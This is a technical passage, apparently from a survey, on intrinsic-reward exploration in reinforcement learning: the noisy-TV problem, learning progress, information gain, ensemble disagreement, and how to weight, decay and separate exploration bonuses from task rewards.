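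Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested both methods in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with and without an added action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Both methods beat plain pixel prediction without this action but were vulnerable to the trap when it was available.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, found a similar limit in a small maze. RND explored the whole maze when the obstacles moved at random, but did much worse when a do-nothing action covered the agent's view with random pixels. An agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error chose that action endlessly.

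### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract the part that their model attributes to chance. Their network makes two predictions for each pixel, its next value and the variance σ̂² around that value. The agent's reward, averaged over all pixels, is

reward = (actual − predicted)² − ησ̂²

where η sets how much to subtract. The team trains the network to minimise

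loss = (actual − predicted)²/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A higher variance estimate reduces the first term, so the network can lower its loss on events it fails to predict. The second term keeps it from estimating a high variance everywhere. If the squared error averages E, the loss is lowest when σ̂² = E/λ. With λ and η both set to 1, a random event that the network has fully learned therefore gives zero reward on average.

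Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their agent in grid mazes of four and six rooms, with an added action that scrambled about half of the agent's next observation. This action made an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visit far fewer places, but their agent was almost unaffected. Their agent also explored best in two video games when agents had an action that displayed random photographs. Without that action, agents using random network distillation (RND) or inverse-model features explored the games better.

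Because σ̂² = E/λ, the variance estimate rises to match any lasting error, including error that more training would remove. Subtracting it can therefore cancel the reward for things worth learning. The team acknowledges this weakness and adds that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which an exploring agent is meant to find.

### Asking what makes sense in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. In their example, a player bets that a hidden die will land on six, and she loses. She couldn't have predicted this, but she can now infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which fully explains the loss under the rules. She therefore has nothing more to learn about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't have made that inference and would learn from betting again.

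The method gives this job to a network called the generator. After each step it looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z that stands for the hidden roll of the die. A second network, the reconstructor, gets the state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome. The reward is

reward = reconstruction error/λ + dependence of z on the state and action

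If the reward contained only the first term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z, making reconstruction perfect and the reward always zero. The second term penalises the generator for putting anything into z that the state and action already reveal, so z keeps only information that becomes available after the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero once the networks reach their best settings, if the networks can represent the environment's true rules.

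"Curiosity in Hindsight" adds a hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts learned features of future observations. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no game reward, plain BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two versions performed equally well. The hindsight version also explored a small maze equally well whether or not it could trigger noise.

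The team ran most comparisons only three times, and the one covering ten hard Atari games only once. The method also needs a third network to measure the dependence, and this network underestimates it when data is limited. Some predictable information can then end up in z, where the agent gets no reward for learning it.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, or improvement in the model's predictions. One network predicts what will happen, and a second learns how reliable those predictions are. The reward is the change in the second network's estimate after each observation. Once the second network has learned how often the first is wrong about a coin flip, its estimate stops changing and the agent gets no more reward for watching the coin. Schmidhuber tested this in a 100-state environment that reacted partly at random. The model's error on the predictable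 reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, the only alternative he tried.

Learning progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy prediction errors. The two errors must also come from similar situations. If a robot stops juggling and looks at a blank wall, its errors will drop sharply even though it has learned nothing.

Lopes and colleagues deal with this by measuring progress separately for each action in each state:

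progress = error without the last k observations − error with all observations

They estimate each error by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. They also add a margin that grows with the spread of the errors, so that a few uninformative samples don't make the agent give up.

They built this measure into R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every action as if it earned the maximum reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times. Their version does so until progress falls below a threshold. In a world of 25 states, some much noisier than others, their version found the best route almost as quickly as a standard R-MAX agent whose required numbers of tries the researchers had matched to the noise. When those numbers were badly chosen, standard R-MAX failed to find the route. When the researchers changed the effects of the actions in one state after 900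 steps, their version resumed exploring there and standard R-MAX did not.

Lopes and colleagues also proved that, in a simple world with fixed rules, expected progress falls in proportion to 1/n² after n observations. This makes sense if the avoidable error after n observations is about c/n, since one more observation removes c/n − c/(n + 1), or roughly c/n². After 100 visits, expected progress has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its initial size, and the standard count bonus to a tenth. A raw progress bonus can therefore fade long before the agent has learned enough. The R-MAX version avoids this with its threshold and margin, but its guarantee is proven only for a finite set of states with fixed rules.

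All of this is hard to apply to images, where exact states rarely recur and retraining a large network with observations left out takes too much computation. Burda and colleagues gave the computation required as a reason for developing RND instead.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

The method that Hou and colleagues call Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, estimates progress with only two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the present observation o and the action a. The program takes the logarithm of its mean squared error, ε. An error model g learns to predict, from the same observation and action, what ε would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. The reward is the difference:

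reward = g(o, a) − ε

The program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program computes ε for the outcome.
2. It stores the outcome in a large buffer and ε in a short queue, which held 100 entries in the maze tests.
3. It pays the agent the reward above, or nothing if the queue is not yet full.
4. At regular intervals it updates the dynamics model from the buffer and the error model from the queue. The queue contains errors from before this update, so g learns how the previous version performed.

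When the agent watches static, the predicted error g and the actual error ε settle at the same average, so the reward averages zero. The agent earns a reward when it observes something learnable, because the new error is lower than g predicts.

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional improvement, so halving the error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error was large or small. Noise makes the proportional improvement smaller. If chance contributes 1 to the squared error and the learnable part halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the total falls only from 1.1 to 1.05, and the reward is less than 0.05. LPM therefore gives an agent little reason to study a faint pattern in a noisy place.

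Hou and colleagues show that comparing the new dynamics model directly with a saved copy of the old one can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something, so they use an average instead. They prove that if the noise is Gaussian and independent across observations, the averaged reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gain, which measures how far the data change the model's beliefs. This rules out a tiny reward for a large gain but allows a large reward for a tiny gain. The proof also averages over possible models, whereas the program averages over recent observations, so the theorem supports the design only loosely.

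In the first experiment, the networks learned pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same image, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. LPM's rewards for both kinds of pair were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps. Rewards from the subtraction method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they were higher for the random pairs.

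The second was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. LPM reached 1,434 of them when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, EDT, which rewards distance from what the agent has already seen in the episode, did slightly better than LPM, reaching 1,276. Averaged over all three versions, LPM visited 7.6% more places than the next best method. LPM visited more places with the noisy wall than without it, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

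The third test used *MountainCar*, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and fed the agent random readings. The table gives the share of the possible positions and speeds that each agent reached, averaged over five runs:

| Source of the reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
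| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, another episodic bonus | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the six other methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, since its result had a margin of ±14.6 points.

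Hou and colleagues also tested LPM with task rewards. LPM did best in four of six Atari games, and its score fell by only 3.9% in *Space Invaders* when they added noisy idle actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. In a maze with deadly lava, it did about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

In the tests with noisy actions, an agent could avoid the noise by giving up an action it didn't need, but it can't do that when its ordinary movements cause the randomness, as at the room boundary. LPM could also reward an agent repeatedly for the same knowledge if the dynamics model forgets one room while training on another, because relearning counts as progress.

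### Recognising the fault

The sign of a noisy-TV problem is an intrinsic reward that stays high after the model has stopped improving. High reward alone isn't enough to diagnose it, because an agent that keeps finding new rooms also receives high reward. A designer can test for the problem by keeping some observations from the agent's most visited places out of training and measuring the model's error on them at regular intervals. If that error has levelled off but the intrinsic reward in those places is still high, the agent is getting rewards for something the model isn't learning.

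The next step is to find the cause of the error. A larger model, a longer memory or more training will reduce the error if the model caused it. If none of them helps, the cause is probably chance. In a healthy run, the reward falls as the agent exhausts an area and rises when it finds another. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, LPM's reward declined and then jumped at around 20 million steps as the agent entered a new region.

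Task scores are a poor substitute for these checks. In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a curious agent learned to go in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because its model could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while its coverage of the maze collapsed. Jarrett and colleagues used the same game's score to measure exploration, and in their tests the trapped agent scored far lower than the one that resisted noise. Since getting trapped can raise or lower the score, a count of the distinct places visited is a more reliable measure.

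Designers can also test for this weakness in advance by adding an action that shows the agent a random picture and counting how often the agent uses it. If they know the real source of noise, the easiest repair may be to remove it from the input to the bonus calculation, while keeping it in the policy's input if the task requires it.

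## Rewarding information gained

Rewards based on learning progress resist noise because they depend on whether predictions improve. Information gain measures learning more directly, as the change an observation makes to the agent's beliefs. Even a surprising observation earns no reward if it leaves those beliefs unchanged.

### Two coins

Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Statisticians now use it widely, for example to design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010).

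Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the world and o for an observation. Then

expected information gain = average over o of KL(beliefs about θ after o ‖ beliefs about θ before o)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the beliefs do not change. The average is weighted by the probability the agent gives each possible observation.

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It knows that another coin is fair. The first flip of either coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so it carries 1 bit of surprise. If the unknown coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the divergence is

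0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Tails gives the same gain by symmetry, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. The expected gain from the fair coin is zero, because neither outcome changes what the agent believes.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula:

expected information gain = entropy of the prediction − average entropy if θ were known

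For the unknown coin this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for the fair coin it is 1 − 1 = 0. The formula subtracts the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, leaving the epistemic part. The program also doesn't have to work out the updated beliefs for every possible outcome.

On average, the total reward from flipping the unknown coin cannot exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty that the agent started with. After a first head, the next flip yields only 0.21 bits on average. A single reward can be misleading, because reward equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. If that second flip lands tails, the agent receives 0.74 bits even though its beliefs return to 50–50, leaving it as uncertain as it began.

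### Beliefs about a network's weights

When a neural network predicts the world, the unknown θ is the best setting of its weights. Exact updating would require an integral over every possible setting, which is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it by giving each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. After each step, the program calculates how these would change if the network trained on the new observation. The bonus is

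bonus = η × KL(updated weights ‖ present weights)

where η sets the scale. If a weight's mean moves from μ to μ′ and its standard deviation stays the same, it adds (μ′ − μ)²/2σ² to the divergence. The same shift therefore earns more in a weight the network was sure about.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated tasks with sparse rewards, which were driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making a cheetah run forward. They ran each method ten times. VIME reached the goals in most cases, while agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never did. Agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly.

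The main drawback is the computation needed for a separate update at every step. The team reduced this computation by treating the weights as independent and taking a single approximate step, but their networks were still small, with one layer of 32 units for the simpler tasks. Hou and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing the learned network with fixed random features, for which a formula gives the information gain directly.

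How VIME scales the bonus also matters to anyone copying it. VIME divides each divergence by a typical value from recent episodes, so the average bonus need not shrink as the network learns. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because once the network has learned everything, the divergences stop varying and the bonus, now about the same everywhere, no longer steers the agent. But if episodes can end early, a constant bonus still rewards the agent for making them last longer.

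### Disagreement among several models

A simpler way to find out what a network doesn't know is to train several and compare their predictions. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five forward models, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

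bonus = (1/K) Σ ‖fₖ(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖²

Here K is the number of models, fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction. The models' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as they train on more data.

The models also come to agree about random events. Suppose a lamp's brightness is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Every model trained to minimise squared error ends up predicting 5, so the disagreement falls to zero, while each model's squared error stays at 25. In a test with handwritten digits, Pathak and colleagues found that the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both predictable and random transitions, whereas prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In the television maze of Burda and colleagues, rewarding disagreement led to better results than rewarding prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

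The variance of the predictions is an imperfect proxy for information gain because it measures only disagreement about the average outcome. If the lamp's brightness might either vary around an average of 5 or always be 5, one look would largely settle which is true. But every model would predict 5 in both cases, so the agent would earn no bonus for looking.

The bonus depends only on the models' predictions, not on what happens next. The program can therefore calculate how a small change in the action would change the bonus, and adjust the policy directly instead of by trial and error. With this method, a real robot arm learned to handle objects in fewer than 1,000 interactions. It touched objects it had never seen in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a curiosity reward. The curiosity policy differed in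 both its reward and its training method, so the comparison with it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the disagreement bonus.

Each model added to an ensemble requires more computation. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single forward model. Using fewer models makes the signal worse. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) reports that its method, which needs no ensemble, significantly outperformed an ensemble method when the ensemble was small.

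### Planning towards what the agent expects to learn

Most exploration bonuses reward the agent only after it has reached a new state, and by the time the policy has learned to return, that state may no longer be new. An agent that can predict where its models will disagree can deliberately go there.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) built an agent called Plan2Explore, described in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. It learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after each action. Five small networks use the list to predict features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the intrinsic reward. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences from the world model, so that the policy learns to choose actions that lead to the most disagreement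 over many future steps. The agent then acts in the real environment, adds what it sees to the training data and repeats the process.

Sekar and colleagues also explain why variance can approximate information gain. They assume that every model's predictions have the same fixed amount of noise. The average entropy with θ known is then constant, so the agent maximises information gain by maximising the entropy of the combined prediction, which grows as the individual predictions move apart. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) had already used planning to seek disagreement between models, but only in environments described by a few numbers rather than images.

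The team tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks. It explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward. Only then did the program receive the reward function, and it trained a policy for the task inside the world model without further practice. The average scores were:

| How the agent collected its data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 |
| Prediction error | 489 |
| Random actions | 342 |
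| Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout | 695 |

The small networks added little computation, since they work on compressed images, but the method requires an accurate world model. Planning ahead mattered a great deal. Plan2Explore outscored a version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience on all eight tasks where both were tested, with 784 against 9 for making a cheetah run. But random actions gave better data than Plan2Explore in four of the 20 tasks, three of which involved turning an object with a finger.

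Exploring without a task also made the world model useful for more tasks. When the team trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward and reused that data for running backward or flipping, Dreamer did about as well as random exploration. Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks.

### Bonuses that fade as the dynamics become known

Caron and colleagues prove that when information gain is added to a task reward, this bonus approaches zero as data accumulate, and the value of each state approaches its value under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and that the agent's beliefs come to concentrate on the true function as it gathers data.

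This can take a very long time. For one type of model, the guaranteed rate after n observations is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. With α = 2, halving the bonus takes eight times as much data for two inputs and 4,096 times as much for 20. The proof also doesn't apply if the model cannot represent the true function, which may well happen with a neural network.

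Caron and colleagues tested the theory in a version of *MountainCar* with more noise at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Expected information gain fell towards zero as an ensemble learned, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero. The team used expected information gain as a bonus to train a policy on imagined sequences. Within 1,000 steps, the agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, compared with eight for an agent rewarded for the entropy of its predictions.

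In their maze tests, combining planning with the bonus worked better than planning without the bonus or adding the bonus to a standard learning algorithm. The combination requires more computation, so it makes most sense where real experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot. In a chain of 50 states, an ensemble did almost as well as more exact Bayesian models, which suggests that designers can often use the approximation that needs less computation.

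A bonus can also fade too soon. For a coin with an unknown bias, the expected information gain from the next flip falls roughly as 1/n after n flips. Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus fading this fast cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour in the true world, though it can bring an agent close to the best behaviour possible given its initial beliefs. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that neither VIME's bonus nor ensemble disagreement comes with a limit on how much task reward the agent loses while exploring. It also lists a 2019 analysis by Lu and Van Roy that uses the square root of the information gain to prove such a limit for worlds small enough to describe in a table.

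### Control is different from knowledge

Another intrinsic reward, empowerment, measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe. For actions a and a later observation o, it is

empowerment = maximum of [H(o) − H(o given a)]

where H is entropy and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the actions and the observation, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

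Suppose an agent has four buttons, and each turns on a different lamp. If the agent presses them equally often, the outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the lamps came on at random whatever the agent pressed, empowerment would be zero.

An agent that already knows which button controls which lamp has nothing to learn from the panel, but its empowerment there is still 2 bits. Reading a sealed letter, by contrast, could be very informative but would give the agent no control over its contents. Empowerment therefore rewards the agent for staying where it has influence, and this reward doesn't fade as the agent learns. Houthooft and colleagues note that empowerment does not explicitly favour exploration.

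### The alarm that may never ring

Even a perfectly trained agent may explore badly if it is rewarded for the wrong experience. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out which policies would maximise each intrinsic reward.

In their main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the machine doesn't report this but leaves the display on, and each button press produces a random colour and a digit that depends on the button. The agent already knows exactly how the display works. In both modes, it observes the display and the alarm on alternate steps.

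Viteri and colleagues compare policies by what an agent could reconstruct from its experience. One policy explores at least as well as another if the record it produces can be used to simulate the other's record as accurately as desired, given enough time. The simulation must work in every possible world, without any hint about which world is real.

Inspecting passes this test. The inspecting agent knows what the alarm did and can simulate the display from the known rule. Playing fails it. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so the playing agent can only guess what the inspection report would have been. Any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in some possible world. Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, yet three common intrinsic rewards favour playing:

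- **Visit counts.** The agent observes one of four labels at each step and earns the standard count bonus for that label. After inspection, almost every label is the same. Over 100 steps, the paper's formulas limit an inspecting agent to about 20.6, while an agent that keeps pressing one button in play mode earns at least 25.2. For any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips inspection.
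- **Surprise.** The first observation has an entropy of 2 bits in either mode. In inspection mode, 1 of those bits reveals whether the alarm will ring, but a reward for surprise treats it like any other. After that, the display's random colours provide another bit every second step, in play mode only. With γ = 0.9, these colours add about 4.7 bits to the return from playing.
- **Empowerment.** The buttons control the digit on an active display, which is worth 1 bit. They have no effect on the alarm or on a display that is off. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore keeps the display on.

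Only the agent's preference for surprise is a form of the noisy-TV problem. Empowerment gives no reward for the random colours, but it does reward the agent for controlling the digits, even though the agent can already predict what each button does.

Discounted information gain leads the agent to inspect rather than play. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. These beliefs have an entropy of 2 bits. Inspection provides 1 bit at once, and listening to the alarm then provides 1 more on average. An agent that plays also gains 2 bits on average in the long run, because continued silence makes a later alarm less and less likely. After ten silent checks, the probability that the alarm will ever ring is only 1 in 1,025. But the playing agent gets its information later, so discounting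 makes it count for less. With γ = 0.9, inspecting earns about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27.

Without discounting, and with unlimited time, the two choices tie at 2 bits. They still differ, because the agent that plays can never rule out a late alarm, even though its uncertainty falls to zero on average. Discounting makes the agent choose the better exploration here only because the better information also comes first.

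### Three bits in instalments or four at once

Rewards based on belief changes can also go wrong in worlds without noise. Suppose an agent must discover a string of four random bits. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn.

Viteri and colleagues compare four ways of rewarding each change in the agent's beliefs. Besides information gain, they use the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible strings, the sum of the absolute changes, and the Hellinger reward, which squares the changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

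| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |

An agent rewarded for absolute changes would take the three bits. At the start, each string has a probability of 1/16. Revealing one bit doubles the probability of eight strings and reduces the other eight to zero, so the changes add up to 1. The next two bits add 1 each. Revealing everything at once raises one string's probability by 15/16 and lowers the others' by 15/16 in total, for a reward of only 1.88. The agent can't earn more than 2 from a single update, so it does better by spreading its learning over several steps. The same preference holds for the Hellinger reward, and for both rewards whenever γ is at least 0.9.

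Both rewards come from work on agents that seek only information, and both lead the agent to inspect in the alarm example. A designer who tested such a reward in only one environment could therefore miss the fault. Information gain and squared change avoid this fault because, on average, their totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end, regardless of the number of steps between them.

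### What the theorem guarantees

Viteri and colleagues prove that this property is enough when the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite and the agent's initial beliefs give every world a probability above zero. The reward is the expected total increase, without discounting, in a continuous and strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. A function is strictly convex if its value at any mixture of two different beliefs is below the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. Using negative entropy as the function gives information gain, and using the sum of the squared probabilities gives the squared-change reward.

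Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better earns strictly more reward. If some available policy can simulate the experience of every other policy, the policies with the highest reward are exactly those that can simulate all the others.

The proof assumes that every world has at least some fixed positive probability a. A simulation with an average error of ε then has an error of at most ε/a in any one world. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so no such a exists, and an agent can have almost no error on average but still be badly wrong about a very late alarm.

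The theorem does not cover discounted rewards, which most reinforcement learning agents use. With γ = 0.9, four bits that arrive after ten steps are worth about 1.4 bits now, so an agent would choose three immediate bits instead.

For any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always rises when exploration improves, but they prove that no algorithm can compute it in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small planning problems, and it led to better exploration than the squared-change reward in 18 of them, though an earlier benchmark had found no advantage.

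All these results concern ideal policies that maximise the reward exactly, for an agent that has a list of possible worlds and calculates its beliefs perfectly. The paper includes no trained agents. VIME and ensembles only approximate those beliefs, and training may never find the best policy. A learning algorithm also tries many policies during training, so it may collect evidence that its final policy would not. An agent trained on visit counts might therefore still inspect the alarm, and one trained on approximate information gain might not.

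## Combining the bonus with the task, and removing it

Adding a bonus to the task reward changes the agent's objective, and the best policy for the new objective may never complete the original task. This can happen even with a good novelty signal. The designer must choose how much weight to give the bonus, how that weight changes during training, how the agent estimates the value of each reward, and whether future bonuses still count after an episode ends.

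### When wandering beats finishing

Suppose reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the episode, the discount γ is 0.99, and every other step earns a bonus b that never shrinks. An agent next to the goal can take the 1 or wander forever, which is worth

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b

If b is 0.01, the two choices are worth the same. If b is larger, the best policy never finishes the task. The distance to the goal doesn't matter, because the agent earns the same bonuses on the way there whatever it does at the end. A discount closer to 1 lowers the threshold. With γ = 0.999, wandering is worth 1,000b, so the best policy never finishes if the bonus is above 0.001.

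If the bonus starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 10% at every step, wandering is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.46, so the agent does better to finish the task. This is true even though the first bonus is five times the threshold.

A count bonus of 0.1/√N falls below 0.01 once the agent has visited a place more than 100 times. When it has visited every reachable place that often, finishing is certain to be worth more than wandering. This takes about 2,000 visits in a corridor of 20 rooms, but about 100 million in a world of a million distinguishable places, and training may end long before then.

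Keeping the bonus below the threshold leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may still fail to learn it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents on a game with an invisible path to a goal worth a reward of 1. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember the safe steps. In one version, they also gave the agent a reward of about 0.0008 whenever it re-entered a familiar tile. With γ = 0.995, collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.16, so reaching the goal is still the best policy. But the small reward was much easier to find than the goal, and the success rates of five types of network with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%.

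### The size of the coefficient

Malegaonkar and colleagues list published bonus coefficients ranging from 0.000003 to 100. Some programs divide the bonus by a running measure of its spread before applying the coefficient, and others don't. A coefficient copied from another project may therefore have a different effect. The team's best value on the path game was 0.03. Raising it to 0.1 reduced success to zero for both networks they tried, although they ran each only once and stopped early.

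Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found no single coefficient for random network distillation (RND) that worked well across the Atari games they examined. Making the weighted bonus about as large as the task reward helped considerably in *James Bond* but lowered the score in *Yars' Revenge*. The difficulty of exploring a game didn't reliably indicate how large the bonus should be, since *James Bond* counts as easy to explore but did better with a large bonus than a small one. RND improved when the team also rescaled the task reward by its running mean and spread, so it makes sense to put both rewards on a common scale before searching for a coefficient.

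The team then compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus on 61 Atari games, using a single coefficient that worked well overall. The probability that RND scored higher was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%. The bonus greatly improved scores in some games and lowered them in others.

A small grid world shows how an exploration bonus can hurt performance on the task. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent in a particular spot at the top of the map. Objects in the bottom corridor moved to random places at the start of each episode, so they kept looking new. The agent with the bonus was drawn to the corridor and earned less task reward than the agent without it.

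### Reducing the coefficient over time

The simplest remedy is to reduce the coefficient according to a fixed schedule. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, set it to 1/(1 + ct), where t is time and c controls the speed of the decay. Very fast decay soon brought their agents close to the highest possible return. Slower decay gave lower returns at first but led to a better policy later. When the coefficient hardly decayed, early returns were even lower.

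Chen and colleagues found that decaying the bonus coefficient linearly worked better than keeping it fixed across their games, but some games needed more exploration late in training. In *Carnival*, their adaptive method increased the relative weight of the bonus near the end, and the score rose sharply.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a linear decay of the bonus coefficient on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The coefficient reached zero halfway through training, and the agent trained on the task reward alone after that. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, perhaps because the game's own rewards were too rare to maintain the routes it had learned. A designer who uses a decay schedule should therefore save copies of the policy before and during the decay, and measure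 their task scores with the bonus switched off.

### Two rewards, two value estimates

Many agents choose actions by estimating the return of each. If an agent learns a single estimate from the combined reward, past bonuses still affect that estimate after the designer sets the bonus coefficient to zero.

Suppose half a point of an action's estimated value comes from old bonuses, and each new experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After the agent has tried the action ten more times without a bonus, about 0.17 points (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) of the excess remain. The excess shrinks more slowly if the estimates for the next states also contain old bonuses. Actions that the agent doesn't try again may keep their inflated values indefinitely.

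Morere and Ramos avoid this by learning two estimates and combining them only when the agent acts:

score of an action = expected task return + β × expected bonus return

If an agent estimates the task reward and the exploration bonus separately, setting the bonus's weight β to zero leaves only the task estimate, with no retraining. This design was compared with a single combined estimate on a small taxi game, in which the agent earns 1 for delivering a passenger and loses 0.1 for each attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. Exploration stopped once the agent had scored above 0.1 in five consecutive test episodes. The agent with separate estimates reached that target in 111 episodes and averaged 0.08 afterward, while the agent with a single estimate took 242 episodes and averaged −33.26.

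These agents kept their estimates in tables. In a large neural network, two estimates usually share most of their layers, so training one can still affect the other. Even with separate estimates, the policy may be shared. RND, for example, trains a single policy on the sum of its two value estimates, so ignoring one estimate does not remove the bonus's effect on that policy.

### Whether the bonus continues after an episode ends

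Separate estimates also let the designer treat the end of an episode differently for each reward. If the bonus return stops at "game over", an agent that dies loses the bonus for anything new it might have found later, which can make it too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. Burda and colleagues therefore let RND's intrinsic return continue into the next episode, so the agent loses only the time it needs to get back through familiar places. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent reached more rooms with this change, though its average score was similar.

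The task return should still stop. Otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

Letting the bonus continue past the end of an episode also reduces the agent's incentive to wander instead of finishing the task. If every step in every episode gives the same bonus, the agent loses no bonus by finishing, so even a small task reward is enough to make it finish. In practice, the start of an episode is familiar and gives a smaller bonus. Suppose each step there gives 0.002, each step in the unexplored region gives 0.015, the agent needs 50 steps to get back to that region, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent then loses about 0.51 in bonuses by finishing, which is still less than the task reward of 1. If the bonus stopped with the episode, wandering in that region would be worth 1.5 and the agent would never finish.

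The two returns can also have different discount factors. Burda and colleagues found that raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, while raising the bonus discount factor by the same amount lowered it. The higher task discount factor lets the agent account for distant rewards, and keeping the bonus discount factor at 0.99 limits how much future novelty counts.

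### Letting the task score set the weight

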